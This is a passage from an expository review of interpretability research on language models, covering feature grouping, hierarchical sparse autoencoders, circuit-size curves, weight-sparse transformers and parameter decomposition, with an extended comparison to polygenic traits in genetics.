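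In August 2026, Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that works. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts, name groups among the 50 most influential features, assign the remaining features in batches, and then merge or discard groups. Running this on a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely.

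They scored the groups with a matching test, in which a model reads a group's description and picks its member from ten features. The automated groups scored 80.8% when GPT-5 mini saw only the 50 most influential features, compared with 66.6% for groups made by people and 22.1% for random groups. For addition, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs of about 200 sums and got 1,885 groups. Only 12 described anything like an arithmetic mechanism, and about two-thirds described surface tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. Yet groups from a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the same kind of test. A high score shows that a group is coherent, as a group for the digit 4 is, but not that it helps to explain the sum. The comparison with Haiku's lookup features is imperfect, because Gemma writes its answers digit by digit and may add differently.

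The method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, which are much of the information people use to read the graph. It also worked less well on raw neurons, placing only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features on the same questions about capitals. ADAG avoids this problem by assigning every neuron to a cluster, even if the cluster has no good name.

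### Dictionaries with levels

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary, so that broad and narrow features exist side by side. Meta-autoencoders do this after the fact. They train a second sparse dictionary on the vectors of the first one's features, so that the New York feature, for example, might break down into a part shared with other U.S. cities and a part of its own. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, change the training instead. A small first block of features has to rebuild the activations as well as it can alone, then the first and second blocks together, and so on:

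loss = Σₗ ‖ *x* − (*x̂*₁ + … + *x̂*ₗ) ‖²

where *x̂*ₗ is what block *l* contributes. This discourages absorption, because a "U.S. city" feature in the first block that stays off for New York leaves an error there, whatever the later blocks do.

A Matryoshka dictionary does not record which features are parents of which. Researchers usually call one feature the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test finds false parents. One feature with no discernible meaning was active on about 20% of tokens and passed as the parent of most narrower features. Another, which responds to words such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those two words.

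They add a second condition. They train a simple classifier to detect when the child is active, take its direction *d*\* as the true direction of the child's concept, and score the pair as

min( *d*\* · *d*(child), *d*\* · *d*(parent) )

The score is high only if the parent's and child's vectors both point towards the concept, so that each helps to reconstruct it. The political feature scored much lower than the time feature's real children.

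Their Tree SAE enforces both conditions. Each feature beyond the first level has a parent and can be active only when the parent is, and the nested loss above makes the two work together. During training, the method moves unused children to parents with large remaining errors. In tests with 80 active features per token, a four-level tree matched or beat an ordinary dictionary and a Matryoshka dictionary on splitting, absorption and reconstruction. It also found many more good parent–child pairs, though partly because training enforces the definition that the test measures. A tree allows each feature only one parent, but a New York feature could belong with U.S. cities, ports or phrases that begin with N, depending on the prompt. A fixed tree therefore can't supply every supernode that a researcher might draw.

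### When a group is a valid unit

A supernode replaces several features with one box, usually described by its total activation. Whether this is legitimate depends on how the members affect later nodes. If member *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and adds *w*ᵢ to a later node for each unit of activation, the group's contribution is Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. When the weights differ, the same total activation can therefore produce different contributions, depending on which members are active.

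| Effects of the two members | Possible contribution of the group |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 to 12 |
| 3 and −1 | −4 to 12 |

If the members of a group have equal effects per unit of activation, moving activation from one to another changes nothing downstream, so their total activation is enough to determine the group's contribution. If the effects differ in size but have the same sign, the total gives the direction of the contribution but only a range for its size. If the signs differ, the total doesn't give even the direction. The test has to cover every later node that matters for the prompt, so the three "Digital" features can be one unit in an acronym and perhaps not elsewhere.

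An experiment on a group can mislead if its members are not exchangeable. Suppose the members with effects of 3 and 1 have activations of 1 and 3, so their total activation is 4 and their contribution is 6. If an intervention elsewhere changes the activations to 2 and 0, the total halves but the contribution is still 6. This problem matters in practice because Ameisen and colleagues report how their interventions change each supernode's total activation.

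Existing methods check the sign more carefully than the size. ADAG's measure of opposed pairs covers signs, but counts two neurons as opposed only if they disagree on every logit traced. The matching test is weaker still, because it checks only the members' meanings. Birardi and Paulo's shuffled labels show that it matters which group a feature is in, but not whether the features within a group are interchangeable. In one of their failures, amplifying the Kansas group made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The group's features seemed to represent Kansas cities in general, so the name "Kansas" hid the distinction that decided the answer. A direct test would suppress one member, strengthen another by an amount that keeps the total the same, and check that the later features and the output of the original network do not change.

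Features with interchangeable effects can still activate under different conditions. If Haiku's various "during" features all raise the same logit equally, they form a valid group for explaining what happens once they are active. But each responds to a different context, so we can't predict from the label "say 'during'" which of them, if any, will be active on a new prompt. Predicting that requires listing each feature's conditions.

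## How genetics explains traits with thousands of small causes

Geneticists have studied systems with long tails of small causes for more than a century. Height, cholesterol levels and the risk of schizophrenia each depend on thousands of inherited differences, nearly all with tiny effects. Geneticists can now partly predict such traits from a person's DNA, although they do not know how most of the differences affect the traits.

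### From Fisher to genome-wide studies

In the early 1900s, followers of Gregor Mendel studied traits that come in distinct forms, as in pea plants. Their opponents, the biometricians, studied continuous traits such as height and believed Mendel's theory could not explain them. The statistician R. A. Fisher largely settled the dispute in 1918, as Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) recount in *An expanded view of complex traits*. Fisher showed that if many genes affect a trait, random sampling of their versions produces a continuous, bell-shaped distribution. The more genes there are, the less each contributes, and the limiting case is called the infinitesimal model.

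A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, and at most variants a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given version. If the version has frequency *p* and each copy adds β to the trait, the variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)β² to the trait's variance. The variances of independent variants add up. Suppose 100,000 variants each have *p* = 0.5 and add 0.15 mm to height per copy. Each variant contributes 0.011 mm² of variance, but together they give height a standard deviation of about 3.4 cm.

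Fisher's model doesn't specify how many variants affect a real trait. Genome-wide association studies, which began in the mid-2000s, showed that far more than 15 regions of the genome affect autism. In 1999, an estimate of at least 15 had seemed strikingly high. Researchers measure up to millions of variants in each participant and test, one variant at a time, whether people with more copies have higher values of the trait. Because they run so many tests, they usually count a variant as significant only if chance would produce an association that strong less than five times in 100 million. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which creates a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so a significant variant marks a region and may not itself be the cause.

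Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that comes from genetic differences. A gene that is identical in everyone contributes nothing to heritability, even if it is essential. Early studies explained little heritability. The first 40 significant regions for height accounted for 5% of it (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019, *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*). Most of the "missing heritability" turned out to come from common variants whose effects were too small to reach significance.

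A larger study of height found 697 significant regions, which explained 16% of the variance in height. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* reports that a later study of over 700,000 people found about 3,290 variants, which explained 24%. By these figures, the first 697 explain an average of 0.023% each, and the additional variants explain about 0.003% each.

### The polygenic score

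A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries:

score = Σₗ βₗ (*g*ₗ − 2*p*ₗ)

Here *g*ₗ is the number of copies of variant *l* the person has, and 2*p*ₗ is the average number in the population. The table shows how to calculate the score for an invented person with three variants that affect height.

| Variant | Effect per copy | Average copies | Person's copies | Contribution |
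|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 mm | 1.0 | 2 | +1.40 mm |
| B | 0.5 mm | 0.4 | 0 | −0.20 mm |
| C | −0.3 mm | 0.8 | 1 | −0.06 mm |

The score predicts that this person will be 1.14 mm taller than average. Real scores may use millions of variants, including many that are not statistically significant, and the better methods adjust the weights for linkage disequilibrium so that they don't count one cause several times. Liu and colleagues point out that such prediction does not require a deep understanding of the biology. However, it needs enormous samples because the effects are so small.

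### Core and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants have independent causal effects on height. As a check, they compared the direction of each variant's effect in a large study with its direction in a smaller, independent sample. The directions tended to agree even for variants with *p*-values as high as 0.5, which look like noise when tested individually. The median variant was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm in height, about a tenth of the median for significant variants.

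The variants for a disease clustered only weakly near genes with a relevant function, which was harder to explain than the number of variants. For Crohn's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and schizophrenia, each category of genes contributed heritability roughly in proportion to its size. The largest contributor in all three was the largest category, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins. However, regions of the genome that are inactive in the relevant tissues contributed little or nothing.

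To explain this, Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and they affect the trait by changing how the core genes behave. Genes regulate one another through densely connected networks, so most peripheral genes are only a few steps from a core gene. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. If each of 100 peripheral genes has a fifth of the effect of one core gene, together they contribute four times as much variance as the core gene.

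Liu and colleagues turned this into a formal model. Let *x*ⱼ be the expression of core gene *j*, meaning how much of its product a cell makes, and let γⱼ be the effect of one unit of expression on the trait. With *M* core genes, the trait is

*Y* = average + Σⱼ γⱼ (*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ) + noise

and its genetic variance splits into three sums:

Σⱼ γⱼ² *V*ⱼ(near) + Σⱼ γⱼ² *V*ⱼ(far) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ 2γⱼγₖ*C*ⱼₖ

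*V*ⱼ(near) is the variance in the gene's expression due to variants close to it (cis effects), *V*ⱼ(far) is the variance due to variants elsewhere (trans effects), and *C*ⱼₖ is the genetic covariance between two core genes. Studies of humans, mice, flies and yeast suggest that distant variants cause 60% to 90% of the genetic variance in expression, and Liu and colleagues use 70%. If the core genes vary independently, the third sum is about zero, and 70% of the trait's heritability comes from distant variants.

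Distant variants account for a much larger share if core genes that rise and fall together tend to push the trait in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 core genes with equal effects and a variance of 1 each, so that the first two sums are 30 for local variants and 70 for distant ones. There are 4,950 pairs of genes, so a genetic correlation of only 0.05 makes the third sum 495, and distant variants then account for 95% of the total. It isn't clear that real core genes behave like this. In blood samples, positive and negative genetic correlations between genes were about equally common, so the third sum is large only if positively correlated genes tend to affect the trait in the same direction and negatively correlated genes in opposite directions.

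### Which genes are core?

Several geneticists objected that the key distinction was vague, and Boyle, Li and Pritchard replied in *The Omnigenic Model* (2017). Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke thought the word "polygenic" already covered the idea. Boyle and colleagues replied that people use it for anything from 20 genes upwards. Cox and others also asked what exactly a core gene is. The original paper had suggested three definitions: the genes whose damage has the strongest effects, the genes with an understandable link to the disease, or a set of genes such that, once we know their versions and expression, the other genes no longer matter. It also allowed that some diseases might have no core genes. Boyle and colleagues wrote that if a precise definition is needed, they favoured the third, limited to the smallest such set.

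Liu and colleagues later defined a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly, without regulating another gene. They admit that this definition is awkward for some genes. PCSK9 is an important target for cholesterol drugs, but it counts as peripheral because it acts by degrading the protein made by another gene. The main regulators of the body clock are also peripheral in a study of whether someone is a morning person. Biologists may therefore care more about some peripheral genes than about many core ones.

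Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, review other criticisms, including that two categories are too few and that the model ignores how genes interact with the environment. They also cite a very large 2022 study of height, which found that only about 20% of the genome seemed to contribute in people of European ancestry, whereas Boyle and colleagues had estimated that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contribute. Subirana-Granés and colleagues still consider the model valuable, and *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026) calls it "now well-supported".

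The most direct test of effects spreading through a network comes from yeast, because biologists know its regulatory network fairly well. Ruzickova, Hledik and Tkačik (2024), in *Quantitative omnigenic model discovers interpretable genome-wide associations*, built that network into a statistical model of gene expression. The model predicted expression about as well as a standard association study with hundreds of times fewer parameters, and it gave a candidate chain of causes for each gene. This is good evidence that knowing the wiring can replace a long list of separate effects, though expression in yeast is a much simpler trait than a human disease. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* reports that 90% of the distant effects it detected in yeast came from a limited number of hotspots. This would make any such network easier to describe, but nobody yet knows whether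 human cells are similar.

In *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025) tested whether core genes in human cells respond as a group. They trained a neural network on 379 genes known to cause inherited conditions resembling ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and used it to predict more core genes. They then examined experiments that raised or lowered the activity of single genes. About a third of these changes affected the core genes differently from the peripheral genes, while random sets of genes showed no such pattern. The neural network used regulatory connections to predict the core genes, so part of the pattern may come from this selection method.

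### Do the effects really add up?

A polygenic score assumes that the effects of genetic variants add up, but variants can interact, and one may matter only in people who also carry another. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much interactions improve predictions for 28 traits, using data on 125,000 people in the UK Biobank. For each trait they trained a neural network and a second version without the nonlinear step in each neuron, so that it could only compute a weighted sum. The nonlinear networks explained a median of 7% more variance than the linear ones, but performed only about 93% as well as existing additive scores. Of the 28 traits, 21 were cancers, and all the participants had European ancestry.

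Even the 7% may not all come from interactions. When Kelemen and colleagues simulated a trait with purely additive causes, the nonlinear network still beat the linear one by 3.7%. If a study has not measured a causal variant, two neighbouring variants that each partly track it can predict it better in combination than separately, which looks like an interaction. In a simulation with missing variants, giving the networks weights already adjusted for linkage disequilibrium removed most of this false advantage.

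Kelemen and colleagues also simulated the opposite case, a trait produced entirely by four-way interactions. The nonlinear network was only about 10% better than the linear one. A simpler example shows how a weighted sum can do so well. Suppose a trait is 1 in people who have both of two independent variants and 0 in everyone else. If 90% of people have each variant, the best weighted sum gives each a weight of 0.9 and explains 95% of the variance. If only 10% have each, the mechanism is the same, but the best weights are 0.1 and the sum explains 18%.

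Other studies support the view that interactions are common but add little to predictions. Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each variant for interactions with a polygenic score that combines many others, which increased statistical power (*Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*). They found 144 interactions, affecting 52 of 97 traits. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* found signs of interactions in all 25 UK Biobank traits studied. Sun, Morgante and Mackay (2026) built polygenic scores that allow for dominance, where one copy of a variant does not have exactly half the effect of two (*Accounting for gene action improves the accuracy of polygenic scores*). These scores explained about as much variance as ordinary ones for all 18 traits, with significantly smaller errors for four.

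### Comparing genes with heuristics

Comparisons between neural networks and biology often concern cell pathways. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares taking a model apart to mapping such pathways, and recommends a complementary perspective from physics. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies the omnigenic model to psychiatry and discusses what other slow-moving sciences could learn from genetics. There is no consensus that polygenic traits are a good guide to neural networks, but some of the problems are the same.

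A polygenic score resembles a surrogate model, such as the weighted sums that Sasaki and colleagues fitted to a language model's choices between two quantities. Both can predict outcomes without describing the mechanism. The simulated trait with four-way interactions shows why a good additive fit is weak evidence that heuristics add up inside the network. The heuristics may interact strongly and still look additive on the prompts tested.

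Correlated features cause the same problems as correlated variants. When two features are usually active together, a surrogate cannot reliably separate their effects. If the dictionary is missing a feature, two features that are partly correlated with it can seem to interact. Researchers can reduce the first problem by changing one feature at a time, which geneticists cannot do in a study of existing people. The second is harder to solve because researchers cannot change a feature that the dictionary does not contain.

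Polygenic scores usually predict less well in populations other than the one they were fitted on. Linkage disequilibrium differs between populations, so a variant that marks a cause in one may not mark it in another. Variant frequencies also differ, which alone changes the best weights from 0.9 to 0.1 in the two-variant example. Explanations of networks have a similar weakness. A surrogate fitted to ordinary prompts may fail on unusual ones even though the network's weights have not changed, just as Sasaki and colleagues' surrogates did worse on near-ties.

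The split between core and peripheral genes partly matches the one between direct heuristics, which favour particular answers, and indirect heuristics, which pass information to later layers. As in the model of co-regulated core genes, a small change early in the network can have a large total effect if later components respond to a shared signal and push the answer the same way. But the definition of "core" that Boyle and colleagues favoured is too easy to satisfy in a transformer. The final residual stream at the last position counts as a complete core for every behaviour, because nothing earlier affects the next token once we know that stream. Calling it the core explains very little, because it contains the combined result of the whole computation.

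Neural networks resemble these genetic systems, but researchers can inspect and change them more easily. Liu and colleagues write that the biggest gap in linking association studies to mechanisms is the very limited knowledge of regulatory networks, and most effects of variants on distant genes are too weak for current studies to detect. In an open neural network, researchers can read every weight, rerun the same prompt with one component changed, and measure the difference without sampling error. Ratajczak and colleagues had to use a second neural network to simulate what happens when two genes change at once, whereas researchers can test the joint effect of changing two attention heads with a few runs of the model.

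Geneticists have their own advantage because their basic units do not depend on the method of analysis. A variant is a difference at a particular place in the DNA, and two laboratories can agree on how many copies someone carries. This is not true of larger units. Subirana-Granés and colleagues describe a method that groups genes by shared patterns of activity, much as researchers group features into supernodes. In a test that matched 322 drugs to 53 diseases, the 987 groups did somewhat better than single genes, scoring 0.63 against 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. However, an algorithm produced the groups, so some may be artefacts. Interpretability researchers who use features face the same risk even with their basic units, because an algorithm produces those too.

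## How many parts a behaviour needs

Geneticists can summarize a trait by how many variants it takes to explain a given share of its variance, and researchers can summarize a network's behaviour in the same way. They rank the components by effect, keep the top *k*, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

*f*(*k*) = [ *m*(*k*) − *m*(0) ] / [ *m*(all) − *m*(0) ]

Here *m* is a score, such as the right answer's average lead in logits, and *m*(*k*) is its value with *k* components kept. Plotting *f* against *k* gives a curve from 0 to 1 that describes the components as a whole without showing which ones they are.

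Suppose a network has 10,000 components whose effects add up exactly. The component ranked *r* contributes in proportion to 1/*r*² in behaviour A and 1/*r* in behaviour B.

| Components kept | Share of A recovered | Share of B recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 10% |
| 10 | 94% | 30% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

A reaches 90% with 6 components and B with about 3,800. A list of ten components would explain A almost completely. For B, each tenfold increase in the list's length adds 20 to 24 percentage points, so the list has no natural stopping point.

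Real curves are less tidy because a ranking based on single ablations puts dormant backups near the bottom, and components that push against the answer can make the curve rise above 1 before it comes back down. The curve doesn't show what the components do, and two behaviours with identical curves may share no components. It does give a researcher an idea of how long an explanation will have to be.

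### Neurons and learned features

A long tail of parts may come from the computation itself or from the units the researcher chose. In an MLP, the researcher can use either the neurons' activations or the entries of the output vector as units. A single neuron usually writes to nearly every entry, so a behaviour that depends on one neuron can seem to depend on thousands of parts when the entries are the units.

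*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits for subject-verb agreement ("The parents are" versus "The parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Earlier work had compared sparse-autoencoder features with MLP outputs, which made the network's own neurons look like a much worse basis for circuits than they are.

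The ranking method also affected the count, and part of the apparent tail came from ranking the neurons badly. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on a matching prompt and averages the gradient along the way. With this ranking, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. They then used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network and computes the gradient once. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, roughly matching the autoencoder features, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour.

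Two hundred neurons are still a lot to explain, and there are far more connections between them. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

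Neurons have also done well outside this task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well different units isolate a single variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. They swapped the chosen units between two prompts and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the prediction held 82% of the time for plain entries of the residual stream and 70% for autoencoder features, both averaged over layers.

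### Training networks to use few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network instead of the units. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

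The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, holding every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, or non-zero weights. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

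The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This behaviour has almost no tail of smaller contributing parts. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network.

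A circuit this small can help predict the complete model's behaviour. Another sparse model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

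Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improves its predictions and its circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. The team has not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and does not expect this kind of training ever to produce a frontier model.

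The experiment shows that closing a string requires very few parts, which means that much of a dense network's circuit must come from how it packs its computations together. It does not show that the dense network contains the same nine-edge circuit in a hidden form. To compare the two networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, whose probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

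*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

### Splitting the weights of a dense network

Parameter decomposition leaves the dense network unchanged and looks for better units in its weights. It tries to write the weights as a sum of many parts so that each input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version that, for each input, keeps the parts with the largest estimated effects. Each part in this version is a complete set of weights for the network, so storing them all takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller parts and, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, trains a function to estimate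 which parts each input needs.

Each smaller part reads one direction and writes one direction, so a weight matrix becomes

*W* = Σ *u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ + Δ

where *v*ₖ is the direction that part *k* reads, *u*ₖ is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the parts leave over.

The method counts parts as unnecessary only if any combination of them can be weakened or removed while preserving the output. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so both count as necessary. If two parts have the same effect and either is enough, only one has to count as necessary.

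Checking every combination is impossible, so the stochastic method samples combinations at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the combination that does the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand it. The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

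These 205 parts have to account for everything the model does at that token, not just one behaviour. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
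| Needed parts, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every part with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every part with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the needed parts costs 0.23 in loss. That sounds small, but the original model spent nearly nine-tenths of its training gaining it.

The count of 205 also depends on how hard the researchers search for a harmful combination of the supposedly unnecessary parts. They measured the divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the decomposed one, which is 0 when the two agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but requiring more of it would mean counting more parts as necessary.

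For the same number of active parts, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the decomposition held up better on an objective it had not been trained for. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies the approach to GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, but nobody has yet shown that it gives a full account of a large model.

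### How the measure changes the count

The share of a behaviour recovered looks like a fact about a circuit, but it depends heavily on the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, the edges between them, or whole paths
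- what to put in place of the original activity
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They then retested the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, and the median rose well above 100% when they also followed the token positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating at every token lowered the score. Replacing activity with its value on another prompt gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Across these variations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

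The score even depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's lead for the right answer is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. The model and the circuit both have an average lead of 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score on the real circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

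Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero removes this information and breaks the model, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but replacing its activity with its value on another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Neither answer is wrong, but the two ablations give different numbers of parts.

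Mueller and colleagues dealt with a related problem, the arbitrary cutoff between components inside and outside a circuit, by scoring the whole curve across circuit sizes. Their benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. One score is the area under the curve, which rewards methods for finding components that help the right answer. The other is the area between the curve and the line at 1. A perfect score here is 0, and a circuit that overshoots the line is penalised as much as one that falls short.

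Random circuits scored about 0.7 on the Mary-and-John task in four models. The best all-round method, which estimates the importance of each edge from gradients, scored between 0.01 and 0.04. A similar method that ranks whole components scored between 0.19 and 0.27, because keeping a component adds all of its edges to the circuit's size. On harder science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the best score was 0.18.

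A behaviour can have a low score and still have a long tail. By the same calculation, behaviour A would score about 0.0004 and behaviour B about 0.11, although B needs more than a third of its components to reach 90%. The score gives circuits of every size equal weight, and circuits containing at least half the network perform well for either behaviour. The score is useful for comparing methods, but plotting the curve with a logarithmic scale for circuit size shows the tail much better.

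### What dictionaries leave unexplained

When the units are learned features, the curve stays below 1 even for a circuit with every feature, unless the circuit also includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues let their autoencoder circuits include this error as a single node, but that node could stand for any number of missing parts.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of this error is predictable in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the network's activation vector to the autoencoder's error vector explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the autoencoders were missing particular regions of the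 activation space rather than making random errors.

By contrast, the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, at least in the middle layers the researchers studied most closely and with the number of active features held fixed. If that pattern continues, enlarging a dictionary will recover features hidden in the linear part of the error but never remove the rest. Engels and colleagues suspect that this nonlinear remainder contains few undiscovered features. When they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so it is unclear whether the two parts differ in kind.

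Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A more thorough search for the best feature strengths cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Autoencoder outputs from the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream each explained at most about 10% of the total error. The tail of a feature circuit may therefore consist partly of features that a larger dictionary would find, and partly of activity that does not break down into such features.

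### Skills as the unit

All these units come from the network's internals. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose units based on what a network learns to do. They were trying to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as it grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their answer has three parts. Knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law:

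*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

where *p*ₖ is the probability that predicting a token depends on the *k*th most common quantum.

Suppose learning a quantum lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the tokens that need it. A model that knows the first *n* quanta still loses an extra *b* − *a* on all the others, so its average loss is

*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + constant · *n*^−α

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss also falls as a power of model size, with exponent α. The smooth curve is then an average over many small jumps.

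Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure. Each input named one of 500 subtasks, and for each subtask the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. As network size increased, the networks solved subtasks quite abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while their average loss fell smoothly.

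In six Pythia language models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. A seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. If α is 0.083, the distribution of quanta has a very long tail. The million most common quanta would cover only about 70% of predictions, and halving the removable loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

In the toy dataset, each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions "monogenic", a term from genetics, and call a prediction "polygenic" if many quanta contribute. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size. The loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each prediction. This is consistent with many heuristics adding up, but it could also happen if skills were not discrete and simply improved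 with scale.

Later work supports the power law more than the sharp boundaries. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical model of how data points cluster. In that model, however, networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually predicts the effect of model size accurately but underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for model size and training steps, which seems closer to published results, but it also fails in some cases.

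If skills improve gradually, the number of skills a model has depends on how well it must perform one for it to count. Researchers counting skills then have to choose a threshold, as they do when deciding which components belong to a circuit.

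## Estimating average behaviour from statistics

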